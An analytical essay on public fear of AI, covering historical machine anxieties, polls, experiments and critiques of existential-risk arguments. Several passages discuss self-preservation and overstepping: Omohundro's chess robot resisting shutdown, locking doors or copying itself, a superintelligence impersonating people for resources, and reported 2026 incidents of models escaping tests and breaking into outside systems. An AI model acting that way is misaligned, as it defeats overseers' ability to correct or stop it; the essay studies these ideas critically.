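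Workers sometimes went further and smashed the machines, but it is hard to say how much they feared them. Mokyr and his colleagues find that the Luddites, who rioted between 1811 and 1816, had different motives in different places. Those in Nottingham were angrier about low wages and working practices than about mechanisation, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire were clearly trying to hold mechanisation back. Counting every machine-breaker as afraid of machines would therefore overstate the fear. Polls could overstate fear of AI in a similar way, since someone who is angry at the owners of AI companies may well say that AI is bad for society.

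The early fears were partly right. Factories wiped out handloom weaving quickly after 1815, and the incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. But machinery didn't impoverish workers as a class in the end, because it could do only a few of the things people do and because it created jobs nobody had foreseen. By many estimates, though, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity gains.

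Mokyr and colleagues note that these worries have often surfaced when growth was weak. During the Great Depression, for example, the labour economist Ewan Clague predicted in 1935 that machines would displace workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system. But the pattern has exceptions. The worry returned in the early 1960s, and in 1964 President Johnson appointed a national commission to study automation. By the time it reported, early in 1966, unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent. Unemployment was also below 4 per cent during the months of 2023 when concern about AI jumped, so a weak job market is unlikely to explain that jump.

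Several of today's fears have precedents in this history. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become." The Greek teenagers who told Sivenas that AI might make them lazy had a similar worry, although they blamed having the work done for them rather than monotonous work. Critics of the factories complained less about a shortage of jobs than about the bell, the locked gates and workers' loss of any say over their hours.

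Even the feeling that competition prevents anyone from stopping is old. William Mildmay conceded in 1765 that machinery might make labour unnecessary, but recommended it because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Mokyr and his colleagues compare such reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what makes sense for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Coxon described the race between AI companies in much the same way.

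Today's machines differ from those of the Industrial Revolution, which replaced strength and dexterity but couldn't read, compare or reason. In 2015 Mokyr and his colleagues thought machines might soon do these things, and found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. They then recalled how often people had said so before. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who predicted that within thirty years the world might need only 2 per cent of its workers to produce all the goods it wanted. By 2025 nothing like that had happened. But chatbots can now read and write, so anyone who relies on the older scares for reassurance has to argue that this ability doesn't matter. The older scares also offer no guide to fears of fakes or extinction, which hardly anyone had about machines like the power loom.

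Computer anxiety, which psychologists studied in the 1980s, was a narrower fear. People who had it were tense about using a computer and worried about pressing the wrong key. It has influenced the study of AI anxiety. According to Lemay and colleagues, Wang and Wang, who wrote the AIAS, defined AI anxiety as a response that "inhibits an individual from interacting with AI", and their eight items about learning would need little rewording to apply to the computers of the 1980s. The definition works for an employee who dreads new software, but it works badly for Hubinger, who interacts with AI all day, and for anyone whose bank uses AI to turn down their loan. People could avoid most of what frightened them about computers by not using them, but avoiding AI does nothing to prevent a layoff or a catastrophe.

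### Dread and the unknown

AI may also frighten people because of the kind of danger they think it poses. From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable each one was. Factor analysis reduced most of these qualities to two scales. A hazard scores high on dread when people see it as uncontrollable, deadly, capable of killing many at once and forced on those exposed to it. It scores high on the unknown scale when they see it as new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both scales and bicycles low on both. People dreaded handguns but felt they understood them, while microwave ovens, then fairly new, were unfamiliar but not much dreaded.

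Slovic found that the public's ratings of overall risk depended heavily on dread, while experts' ratings depended more on expected annual deaths. This difference helps explain why low death figures did so little to reassure people about nuclear power.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, describe AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", which would put it near nuclear power. They based this description on earlier research and didn't ask anyone to rate AI for dread. AI also probably doesn't belong at a single point. A phone scam that uses a cloned voice is fairly easy to understand, harms one family at a time and leaves the victim some chance to hang up. Human extinction would be as catastrophic and involuntary as a hazard can be, and nobody has any experience of it. A person asked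 to rate "AI" would have to average the two, or pick one without saying which.

In the ABC News poll, extinction came last of five worries, well behind hacking and job losses, though it would probably have come first if dread governed people's answers. This may be because the poll asked whether the risk was high. Many people would take that as a question about likelihood, and a person can dread something she considers unlikely.

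Research by Rafe and his colleagues suggests that some of the concern comes from the person rather than the technology. They sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups with similar patterns of answers to nine questions about AI in a Pew survey. The most worried group, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 per cent. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious its members considered speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel in their own communities. AI has almost nothing to do with drunk driving, so either some people are readier than others to see danger anywhere, or some are readier to choose the strongest answer on a form, and we can't tell which from a poll.

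Research in Slovic's tradition has also found that people who consider a technology useful tend to consider it safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares academic AI experts with the general public, notes this pattern. It also appears in research on nuclear energy, gene technology and other fields. Usefulness and safety are logically separate, since a drug can be both very useful and very dangerous. But if people don't separate them, someone who finds a chatbot handy will judge its risks to be lower, whatever the risks are.

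### What headlines and talks do

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, cite an analysis of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often raises existential risk. Headline counts don't measure how coverage affects readers, so they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

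Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In some versions they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

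Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 7 and 6 per cent of the range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31 points, or about 3 per cent of the range. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for several to look true by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The results on the five-point scale remained statistically significant after the correction, but the one on the ten-point scale didn't.

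The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, and found no consistent sign that it does. After reading about extinction, people in the first experiment rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, readers thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened (a drop of 0.42 on a ten-point scale), but this result fell just short of significance after correction and didn't recur in the third. In every group of the third experiment, people considered present harms likelier than existential ones. They also thought the two would matter about equally if they happened, which is hard to reconcile with what extinction means. Perhaps some of them gave a general impression of AI instead of imagining each outcome.

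These experiments are the best evidence that coverage influences what people believe about AI, but the effect was small. It may be larger outside the experiments, where people read more than five headlines, or it may fade by the next day. The experiments also measured beliefs, not fear, so a participant whose rating of AI's capacity for catastrophe rose from 3 to 4 may or may not have become more afraid.

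A long talk seems to change people's views more than a few headlines do. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised its case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put common objections to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the views of 89 audience members. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 per cent before the event to 56.9 per cent after it.

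The change depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Those who had heard a great deal went up by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's objections, but only two experts changed their estimates, so this could just as easily be chance.

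The survey has obvious weaknesses. Everyone in the room had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and there was no comparison group. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and the talk may not have persuaded them. The audience may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous. It seems safe to conclude that a good hour-long argument can change some newcomers' views, at least immediately afterward.

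### Warnings from the industry

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest award for their work on AI.

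The statement may have contributed to the jump in Pew Research Center's figures between polls taken in December 2022 and in July and August 2023. But most people also first heard of ChatGPT in those eight months, and many tried it. Two polls, one before these events and one after, can't show how much each contributed. Polls asking the same question in April and June 2023 could have isolated the statement's effect much better.

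Kestin and Soares cite two later polls that used the statement's exact wording. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. There was no equivalent poll from before the statement to compare with either result. The 70 per cent figure is also a poor measure of fear, because even someone who thinks the risk is tiny can agree with the statement.

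Two more warnings came in 2026. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a slower pace. Pew's latest poll ended in June, before either appeared. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac each polled before and after at least one of the warnings, and their results barely changed.

One reason may be that a warning has most effect on people who haven't heard it before, though this is a guess based on Soares's small and unusual audience. In 2023 most Americans hadn't heard that the makers of AI thought it might kill everyone. Three years later the idea was familiar, and a new letter mainly reached people who had already made up their minds about the old one. Political allegiance also seems to matter, because conservatives could hear the same warnings as liberals but only liberals became more worried about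 extinction.

Of all the causes considered here, insiders' warnings have the best claim to be evidence as well. Films about sharks sell tickets whether or not sharks bite, but researchers who study a model's behaviour would presumably be less alarmed if it behaved well. How much less is open to dispute, since people who worry about AI are more likely to go into safety research in the first place, and some critics think that the warnings serve the industry. A listener who becomes anxious after reading Hubinger has nevertheless responded to something that could count as a reason, which isn't true of a listener who has just seen *R.U.R.*

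### Jobs and fakes

Fear of unemployment has risen among Americans without general concern about AI rising with it. According to Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025), the share of Americans afraid of being unemployed rose from 30.1 per cent in 2024 to 44.6 per cent in 2025. Fears of becoming seriously ill and of air pollution changed by less than two points, so Americans hadn't simply become more fearful in general. Yet the share who told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between August 2024 and June 2025. If insecurity about one's own job were a main source of that concern, one would expect the concern to have risen too. Perhaps most of the people newly afraid of unemployment were thinking of tariffs, interest rates or their employer's orders. Insecurity may still matter a good deal in occupations where AI is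 the obvious threat, such as translation or illustration, and a national average would not show that.

The argument that fakes cause anxiety relies mostly on therapists' reports and common sense. In a Boston 25 News article, the therapy company Thriveworks reasons that having to question every image "can add a layer of hypervigilance to daily life", but it offers no data. Tracy Foose's discovery that a company could copy her convincingly enough to fool her illustrates how this can happen. To test this, a researcher could compare people who were fooled by a cloned voice with people who got the same call and hung up.

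### Using AI

Chapman's 2026 survey found that frequent users of AI worry about it less. For example, 46 per cent of those who used it at least weekly were afraid of it harming the political process, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it, according to Gazzetta.gr's Greek report on the survey, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. David Brancaccio told Marketplace listeners that he couldn't tell from the data whether familiarity leads to trust or people who like technology are optimists to begin with.

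Research in Slovic's tradition also suggests that people may rate AI as safer simply because they find it useful. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that Americans who used AI daily in the spring of 2025 were more likely than others to be men, live in cities, have a graduate degree and earn over $100,000. Such people may have less to fear from AI, or may think they do.

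Age differences suggest that familiarity doesn't simply calm people. In the same data, about 12 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds used AI every day, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Yet Pew found that concern had risen most steeply since 2023 among adults under 30. In Türkiye, Uğur and Dursun found users slightly more anxious than non-users, while Sivenas found no significant difference in Greek classrooms. Familiarity could still calm individuals while something else, such as a bad job market for graduates, alarms their whole generation. Giving an AI tool to a random half of a group for a few months could show whether familiarity calms people, at least for that tool.

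Perlis and colleagues seem at first to contradict Chapman. In their survey of 20,847 adults, heavier users of AI had more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. On a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, daily users scored about one point higher than people who never used AI, after adjusting for age, income and similar differences. Thirty-two per cent of daily users reached the usual threshold for moderate depression, compared with 26 per cent of everyone else.

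The two findings don't contradict each other, because Perlis and his colleagues didn't ask about fear of AI. They measured anxiety with two general questions, about feeling nervous and being unable to stop worrying over the previous two weeks, and a person could answer yes to both because of a divorce. Chapman's questions were about AI, not general anxiety. A man with depression who uses a chatbot to plan his meals and thinks it will benefit democracy would fit both findings. If anything, the two together suggest that fear of AI is a small part of most people's anxiety. If it were a large part, frequent users should have fewer symptoms than other people.

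The study also can't show that AI makes people depressed. Perlis and his colleagues say their results could mean that AI use leads to depression, that depression leads to AI use, or neither. They found the link only for personal use, not for work or school, and it was absent among 18- to 24-year-olds. The link remained after they adjusted for social media use.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues then looked for an effect over time. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), they used survey data to imitate a randomised trial. They weighted people who used AI at least several times a week so that they resembled those who used it less, then compared the two groups' later depression scores. The frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. So frequent use had no detectable effect, and a rise as large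 as the one-point gap in the earlier study is unlikely. However, only 16 per cent of the original 19,099 participants came back for the follow-up, and those who became very depressed may have been among the missing.

Other research suggests that distress may lead to AI use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Those who were anxious or depressed were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, how often students used AI was unrelated to their symptoms of depression. Students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for company or help with writing had slightly more.

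The Chinese researchers also asked students how anxious they became when AI was unavailable. Using AI can cause this feeling, and someone could reasonably call it AI anxiety. But a student who panics because the chatbot is down the night before a deadline is afraid of having to manage without AI rather than of AI itself.

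## The argument that the fear rests on confusion

Some critics think that people fear uncontrollable AI because they misunderstand what AI is. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made this case in their 2017 article "AI Anxiety". They use the phrase only for the fear that AI will get out of control, so their argument doesn't apply to fears about jobs, fakes or surveillance.

Johnson and Verdicchio were responding to warnings from Gates, Musk and Hawking, and above all to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a machine improves itself, plans in secret and finally attacks humanity. They blame such alarm on three errors: people forget the humans on whom AI depends, misunderstand what it means for a machine to be autonomous, and imagine an endpoint without the steps that would lead there. Their *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), published later that year, makes several of these points more strongly.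 It is addressed to AI researchers, whom they hold partly responsible for what the public believes.

### An exchange with no people

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish an AI program from an AI system. A program is lines of code, and by itself it changes nothing in the world. A system is the program together with the people who build, run and maintain it and interpret what it does. On a stock exchange, for example, people have to install a trading program and recognise its output as an offer to buy shares. They call overlooking these people "sociotechnical blindness". (The questionnaire factor that borrowed the name measures something else.) They compare Bostrom's scenario to a global stock exchange that trading bots have taken over and keep running, even though nobody wants to make money any more and there are no companies behind the shares.

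According to this argument, AI affects the world only as part of a system that includes people, so scenarios like Bostrom's, in which future AI works without people, are unrealistic.

The premise that AI needs people is true today, but it covers two kinds of dependence. Trading depends on what people think, because a string of digits is an offer only if somebody treats it as one. Bots on a deserted exchange wouldn't really be trading. But Johnson and Verdicchio also mention a furnace that software turns on and an aeroplane that software steers. The furnace would heat an empty house, and a plane that flies into a mountain crashes whatever anyone thinks. Like the crash, the harms in Bostrom's scenario don't depend on what people think.

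The other kind of dependence is material, since AI systems need people to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for this reason, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that it could probably get resources without willing help, for instance by making money on financial markets or impersonating people. Even without such methods, a system can depend on people without needing their approval, just as a fraudster's house gets electricity as reliably as anyone else's.

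The premise that the scenarios leave people out is weaker. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves report that Bostrom's machine prepares in secret, which it would need to do only if people could stop it. Their other main target is the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) begins with the military and economic pressures behind autonomous systems, and says the systems are likely to do harm "unless they are very carefully designed," which makes the outcome depend partly on their designers.

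The charge of blindness fits some of the publicity better. Cision's press release for Omohundro's paper is headlined *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, which presents the robots as acting alone, although the text recommends extreme caution in designing them.

Other researchers have included people in their analysis of AI and still found a danger. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) treats AI as inseparable from its social setting, and lists catastrophic failure among the possibilities that autonomous systems introduce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans, institutions, infrastructure and incentives as parts of the system alongside the AI. One danger it identifies is that people may delegate so much that they lose any practical way to contest or replace the machines. This danger is easier to see when the analysis includes people, because it comes from what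 they hand over.

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) introduced a chess-playing robot to show that a harmless goal can lead to harm. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. The function doesn't penalize murder, so the robot may kill a person who keeps trying. It may also rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors.

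Johnson and Verdicchio think Omohundro has taken a metaphor literally. Humans are autonomous in the sense that they can choose freely, which is also why people hold one another responsible. Computers are autonomous in a much weaker sense, which Johnson and Verdicchio explain with two programs. One prints the first hundred prime numbers, and the programmer has fixed every step in advance. The other buys shares in the best company available and breaks ties with a random number. Its purchases are determined only while it runs, and its designers can't predict them because they don't know what data it will receive. But it has no free will and no interests of its own. A Roomba, a floor-cleaning robot, is unpredictable in the same way, but its owner can be sure it won't climb the walls.

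Their argument about the robot goes roughly like this:

1. Machines have only the thin, computational kind of autonomy.
2. A chess robot would kill to stay switched on only if it had something like the human kind, including a wish to survive.
3. So a chess robot would not do this, and anyone who fears that it would has confused the two kinds.

Even if the first premise is true, the argument depends on the second, which appears to be false. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and there is an even chance that a roboticist will unplug it today. If it does nothing, it can expect 500 wins. If it locks the workshop door, it loses enough time to win ten games but stays on, so it can expect 990. A program that always selects the action with the most expected wins will lock the door, though nothing in its calculation represents fear of death, free will or a wish to survive.

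The designers could subtract 5,000 points for locking anyone out, and the robot would then do nothing. But if they hadn't thought to penalise it for copying itself to another computer, and copying also meant forgoing ten games, it would do that instead. The figures are invented, but the example shows how little the argument assumes about the robot's mind. It also illustrates what Omohundro meant by a "drive", a tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it. According to Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro's website, such drives also apply to companies, insect hives and bacteria, but not to a system with an odd goal such as turning itself off.

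In *The Superintelligent Will*, published five years before *Reframing AI Discourse* and in the same journal, Bostrom (2012) warned against thinking of machines as people. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The covers assumed that an insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom also objects to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, he points out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He thinks a machine could protect itself for a similar reason, because surviving helps it do something else.

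Johnson and Verdicchio concede most of what the argument needs when they define AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal without a programmer fully specifying their course of action. Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems slides, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), define autonomous systems in nearly the same way, as systems that pursue goals in ways their designers did not plan.

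Their criticism still has some force. Omohundro compares the robot to "a paranoid human sociopath", so it is understandable that readers picture one. Johnson and Verdicchio are also right that the chess programs of their time would never resist being unplugged, because those programs modeled only the board. Omohundro's robot has to know about plugs, roboticists and banks. He doesn't explain how it would learn about them, and when his critics wrote, nobody knew whether a machine could.

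### Who put the knife there?

Johnson and Verdicchio also ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab someone, a robot needs an arm, sensors that can locate the victim, and software to control both. A robot that plays chess needs none of this, so somebody must have added it. More generally, they argue that a robot can pull a trigger only if its memory contains an instruction to do so, whether a programmer wrote the instruction or the machine learned it. They say that anyone who thinks otherwise believes in magic.

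The general point is true, but the phrase about learning concedes a lot, because nobody has to choose an instruction that a machine learns, or even know that it is there. Johnson and Verdicchio add that a designer's choice always lies behind the machine's goal. That is also true, and in Omohundro's example the designer chose that the robot should win at chess. But a person can choose a goal without choosing, or foreseeing, what a machine will do to reach it.

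Hardware limits software less than it limits a vacuum cleaner, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points out that AI "can be entirely software". To reassure readers about unpredictable programs, Johnson and Verdicchio mention a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users. They note that it learned only new things to tweet, and did not learn to use internet banking. This was a fair observation in 2017, but the agents of 2026 can write and run code and use the web, so the actions open to them include most of what a person can do with a computer. They still have limits, but breaking into a bank's network is no longer clearly beyond them.

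Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, makes much the same argument after the release of ChatGPT. He argues that real agency requires an intention of one's own, an inner picture of the situation and a conscious decision. In his view, AI systems get their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, and ChatGPT's answers vary because its developers built in some randomness. He concludes that describing these systems as independent agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that deploy them.

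Rehak is probably right about the diversion. His account of agency matters less to the danger, because a deterministic process can be very hard to stop. He himself mentions high-speed trading software, which he says has caused crashes through complexity and error, without any intention. He also limits his claim to a world in which nobody has built a general AI, so he doesn't rule out what Bostrom was writing about.

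### The missing steps

The remaining confusion is about how technology develops. Johnson and Verdicchio complain that futurists jump to the endpoint. Getting from the AI of 2017 to a superintelligence would take enormous technical leaps and many human decisions about what to fund, what to build and which tasks to hand over to machines. The outcome therefore depends on more than the nature of computation, and a scenario that skips these decisions makes a possible future look settled.

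The premise that people are involved at every stage is hard to dispute, but it may be too weak to show that the fear rests on confusion. Johnson and Verdicchio concede that human decisions may become more and more distant from what the machines do. They claim only that these decisions will have been part of the process "at one point or another," which is true of every machine ever built, including those that have killed people.

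Swoboda and colleagues find the same weakness in a related argument, that human failings cause every danger from AI, so it is enough to address those failings. They reply that if every harmful decision counts as a failing, the claim is trivially true and useless as a guide to action. But specifying which failings matter may require studying the doomsday scenarios to find out which decisions are dangerous.

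A bad outcome can also happen even when it takes many human decisions to reach it, as with climate change and the First World War. Each person involved may not see where the decisions are leading, or may see but be unable to stop the others. Swoboda and colleagues call such decisions "checkpoints" and list five, from whether to build a superintelligence at all to whether to switch it off. They think the later ones offer little protection, since a machine much cleverer than people would expect someone to try to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was more confident in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice the trouble and turn the computers off. Johnson and Verdicchio are closer to Swoboda and colleagues, warning that switching AI off will have worse consequences as people come to depend on it.

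The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build the system. It works only if people recognise a dangerous system before it exists and competing companies and countries agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either condition will be met. They point out that no leading AI laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. That refusal may not be permanent, since Amodei was arguing for a slower pace by September 2026. But his essay was an appeal to other people, and he probably would not have written it if Anthropic could have settled the matter alone.

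The objection is much stronger against anyone who says that catastrophe is inevitable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies a version of it to scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over work, culture and government. He objects that in these scenarios all the feedback makes things worse and nobody organises a movement to resist, whereas history suggests that somebody would. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

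Jedlička still thinks the future could be dangerous. He expects opposition to make events harder to predict, and possibly to cause serious social conflict before any very powerful AI exists. He compares this with a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing make it fail. If he is right, people's ability to act makes a particular forecast of doom less likely to come true, but it also adds some dangers the forecasters left out.

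### Follow the humans

Johnson and Verdicchio think anxiety about AI is justified, but that it should be directed at the people who invest in AI, design it, decide when it has had enough testing, and build it into institutions. These people may be negligent because automation promises such large benefits, and they may serve some groups at the expense of others. Johnson and Verdicchio write that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control" and that this is already "quite real for certain systems of today."

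So they accept that people could lose control of AI, and mostly dispute where to direct the worry. Focusing on the people behind AI is sound advice if the aim is to do something useful, since a government can fine or regulate a company but not a program. But the machine is still worth worrying about. If a neighbour lets a dangerous dog run loose, it makes sense to be angry with the neighbour and afraid of the dog. Watching only the humans would also miss the case in which a careful, well-meaning team builds a system that does something they never expected.

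The alarm of 2026 already follows much of their advice, since Coxon's complaint was about the companies and the race between them.

The escapes and break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 support each side in part. People designed the tests in which they happened, gave the models their tools and misconfigured some of the safeguards, so it is possible to identify who created the danger. Johnson and Verdicchio would add that the companies are responsible. They argue similarly about an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, in which a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Matthias thinks nobody could justly be held responsible, but Johnson and Verdicchio say the designers should also have given the dog a goal of avoiding obstacles.

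They are right about the dog, but it is easy to say after an accident what someone should have done. A misconfigured test explains how a model was able to reach an outside system, but not why it broke in when nobody had asked it to. An ordinary program behind the same faulty barrier would have stayed where it was. The incidents are therefore evidence that software can take harmful steps towards a goal without human-like autonomy, which the argument about the chess robot was meant to rule out. They are weak evidence about extinction, because people noticed and intervened, and the damage was limited.

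### Bad causes and false beliefs

Judging whether a belief is true by where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A swimmer's fear of sharks may come entirely from a film, but that doesn't make the shark beside him harmless. A bad origin can leave a belief without support, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

It would be a fallacy to conclude that AI isn't dangerous because people's fear of it comes from confusion. Johnson and Verdicchio come close to this in their abstract, where they call many of the warnings unrealistic and then explain that much of the fear is "based on misunderstanding and confusion about what AI is and can ever be." The title adds to this impression because it names an emotion, although most of the article is about other people's arguments.

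On the whole, though, they don't commit the fallacy. Most of their criticisms address what Bostrom and Omohundro claim, such as that a robot would protect itself, rather than what led the two to claim it. Pointing out a false premise is an ordinary way to attack an argument. Their criticism of the chess robot makes a different mistake, because Omohundro doesn't need the premise they attack. They also end by saying that there are good reasons for anxiety, which they couldn't say if they thought the confusion alone showed the fear to be unfounded.

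The article is more open to the objection that refuting one argument for a conclusion doesn't refute the conclusion. Even if the chess robot were pure confusion, there could be a better argument for the same danger, so "unrealistic" is too strong a word for what the article shows. People who cite it as proof that only the ignorant worry about losing control of AI go further than the article does, and they do commit the genetic fallacy.

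### What the diagnosis shows about the public

Johnson and Verdicchio offer no survey or experiment to show that confusion causes the fear. They assert that non-experts who hear that a machine is autonomous imagine something with free will. That is plausible, and a researcher could test whether this confusion causes fear by explaining the difference between machine autonomy and free will to a random half of a group, then comparing how afraid the two halves were.

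The existing evidence is thin. Lemay and colleagues blamed killer-robot stories for only part of their students' anxiety, and thought that making people more ready for new technology was unlikely to reduce that anxiety. *Minding the gap(s)*, a study at the University of Bologna, also argues that one can't understand AI apart from society. It finds both the hopeful and the fearful stories full of exaggeration, but people can exaggerate a danger without being confused about autonomy.

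Polls also suggest that most Americans are aware of the people behind AI. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, a majority worried more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own. Ignorance doesn't explain the fear of someone like Hubinger either, since he studies these systems for a living. He may be wrong, but he is unlikely to think that Claude has the free will of a person.

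Johnson and Verdicchio have had more influence on how scholars study talk about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites their article as important work on how newspapers represent AI, and examines how stories about AI's risks limit what governments do. This takes up their concern that stories without people in them may leave governments with nobody to regulate. Such stories can have that effect whether or not the danger is real.

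Johnson and Verdicchio's most useful contribution on the danger itself is a set of questions to ask about any frightening scenario: what the system can do, who gave it the means, and who could have refused. They write that the new kinds of computing needed for the machines Omohundro imagined are "neither probable nor improbable, but simply unknown." If that is right, some anxiety about these machines would be fitting on Fritz's account, because nobody can rule them out as one can rule out Bigfoot.

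## The argument that the fear is a moral panic

Johnson and Verdicchio traced the fear of AI to mistakes about machines. Other critics focus more on who spreads the fear and who gains from it. They call it a moral panic, a term from the sociology of crime.

### Cohen's model

The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced the term "moral panic" in a 1972 book about the mods and rockers, two groups of young people whose seaside fights alarmed Britain. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes Cohen's account of how a panic unfolds. A condition, episode or group of people comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The media present it in a stylised, stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and recognised experts announce what is wrong and what to do. The authorities find a way to cope, usually one that already exists. The trouble then disappears,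 goes underground, or gets worse and becomes easier to see. Some panics survive only in folklore, but others lead to changes in the law.

Cohen called the people who get the blame "folk devils". The threat may be real or imaginary. Garland treats street robbery, which set off a panic in 1970s Britain, as a fairly serious problem. The satanic child abuse that alarmed Britain in the early 1990s seems never to have happened, although people were still in prison because of it when Garland wrote.

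Garland also lists the textbook features of a panic: concern, hostility towards the people blamed, broad agreement, an exaggerated idea of the threat, and a reaction that can fade as suddenly as it began. Public alarm about AI has some of these. People are concerned, and a few are hostile enough to have vandalised an AI research institute in Montreal. But American liberals and conservatives disagree about the danger of extinction, and so do experts. The alarm has not faded either, as Pew's figure for concern has held steady for three years. The argument depends mostly on the remaining feature, whether people exaggerate the threat.

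### An inverted panic

In November 2026 Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, gave the argument its fullest form. Sasha Luccioni works at the Sustainable AI Group in Canada, and Travis LaCroix teaches at Durham University in England. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The word "AI" has no single referent. It covers methods, products, data centres and machines that nobody has built.
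2. Public alarm about AI resembles a moral panic, because people blame "AI" as if it were one powerful being and fear it more than the harm justifies.
3. AI companies drive this alarm and profit from it, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful.
4. Alarm about a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm that particular systems do now.
5. So people who protest against "AI" in general help the companies they oppose, and laws meant to govern "AI" in general will fail.

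In the moral panics Cohen described, powerful people usually denounced a weak group. In the panic over AI, Luccioni and LaCroix say, powerful people are instead warning the public about their own products. They call the anxieties underneath the panic "genuine and justified" and blame them on problems such as pollution, insecure work and the concentration of power.

### One word for many things

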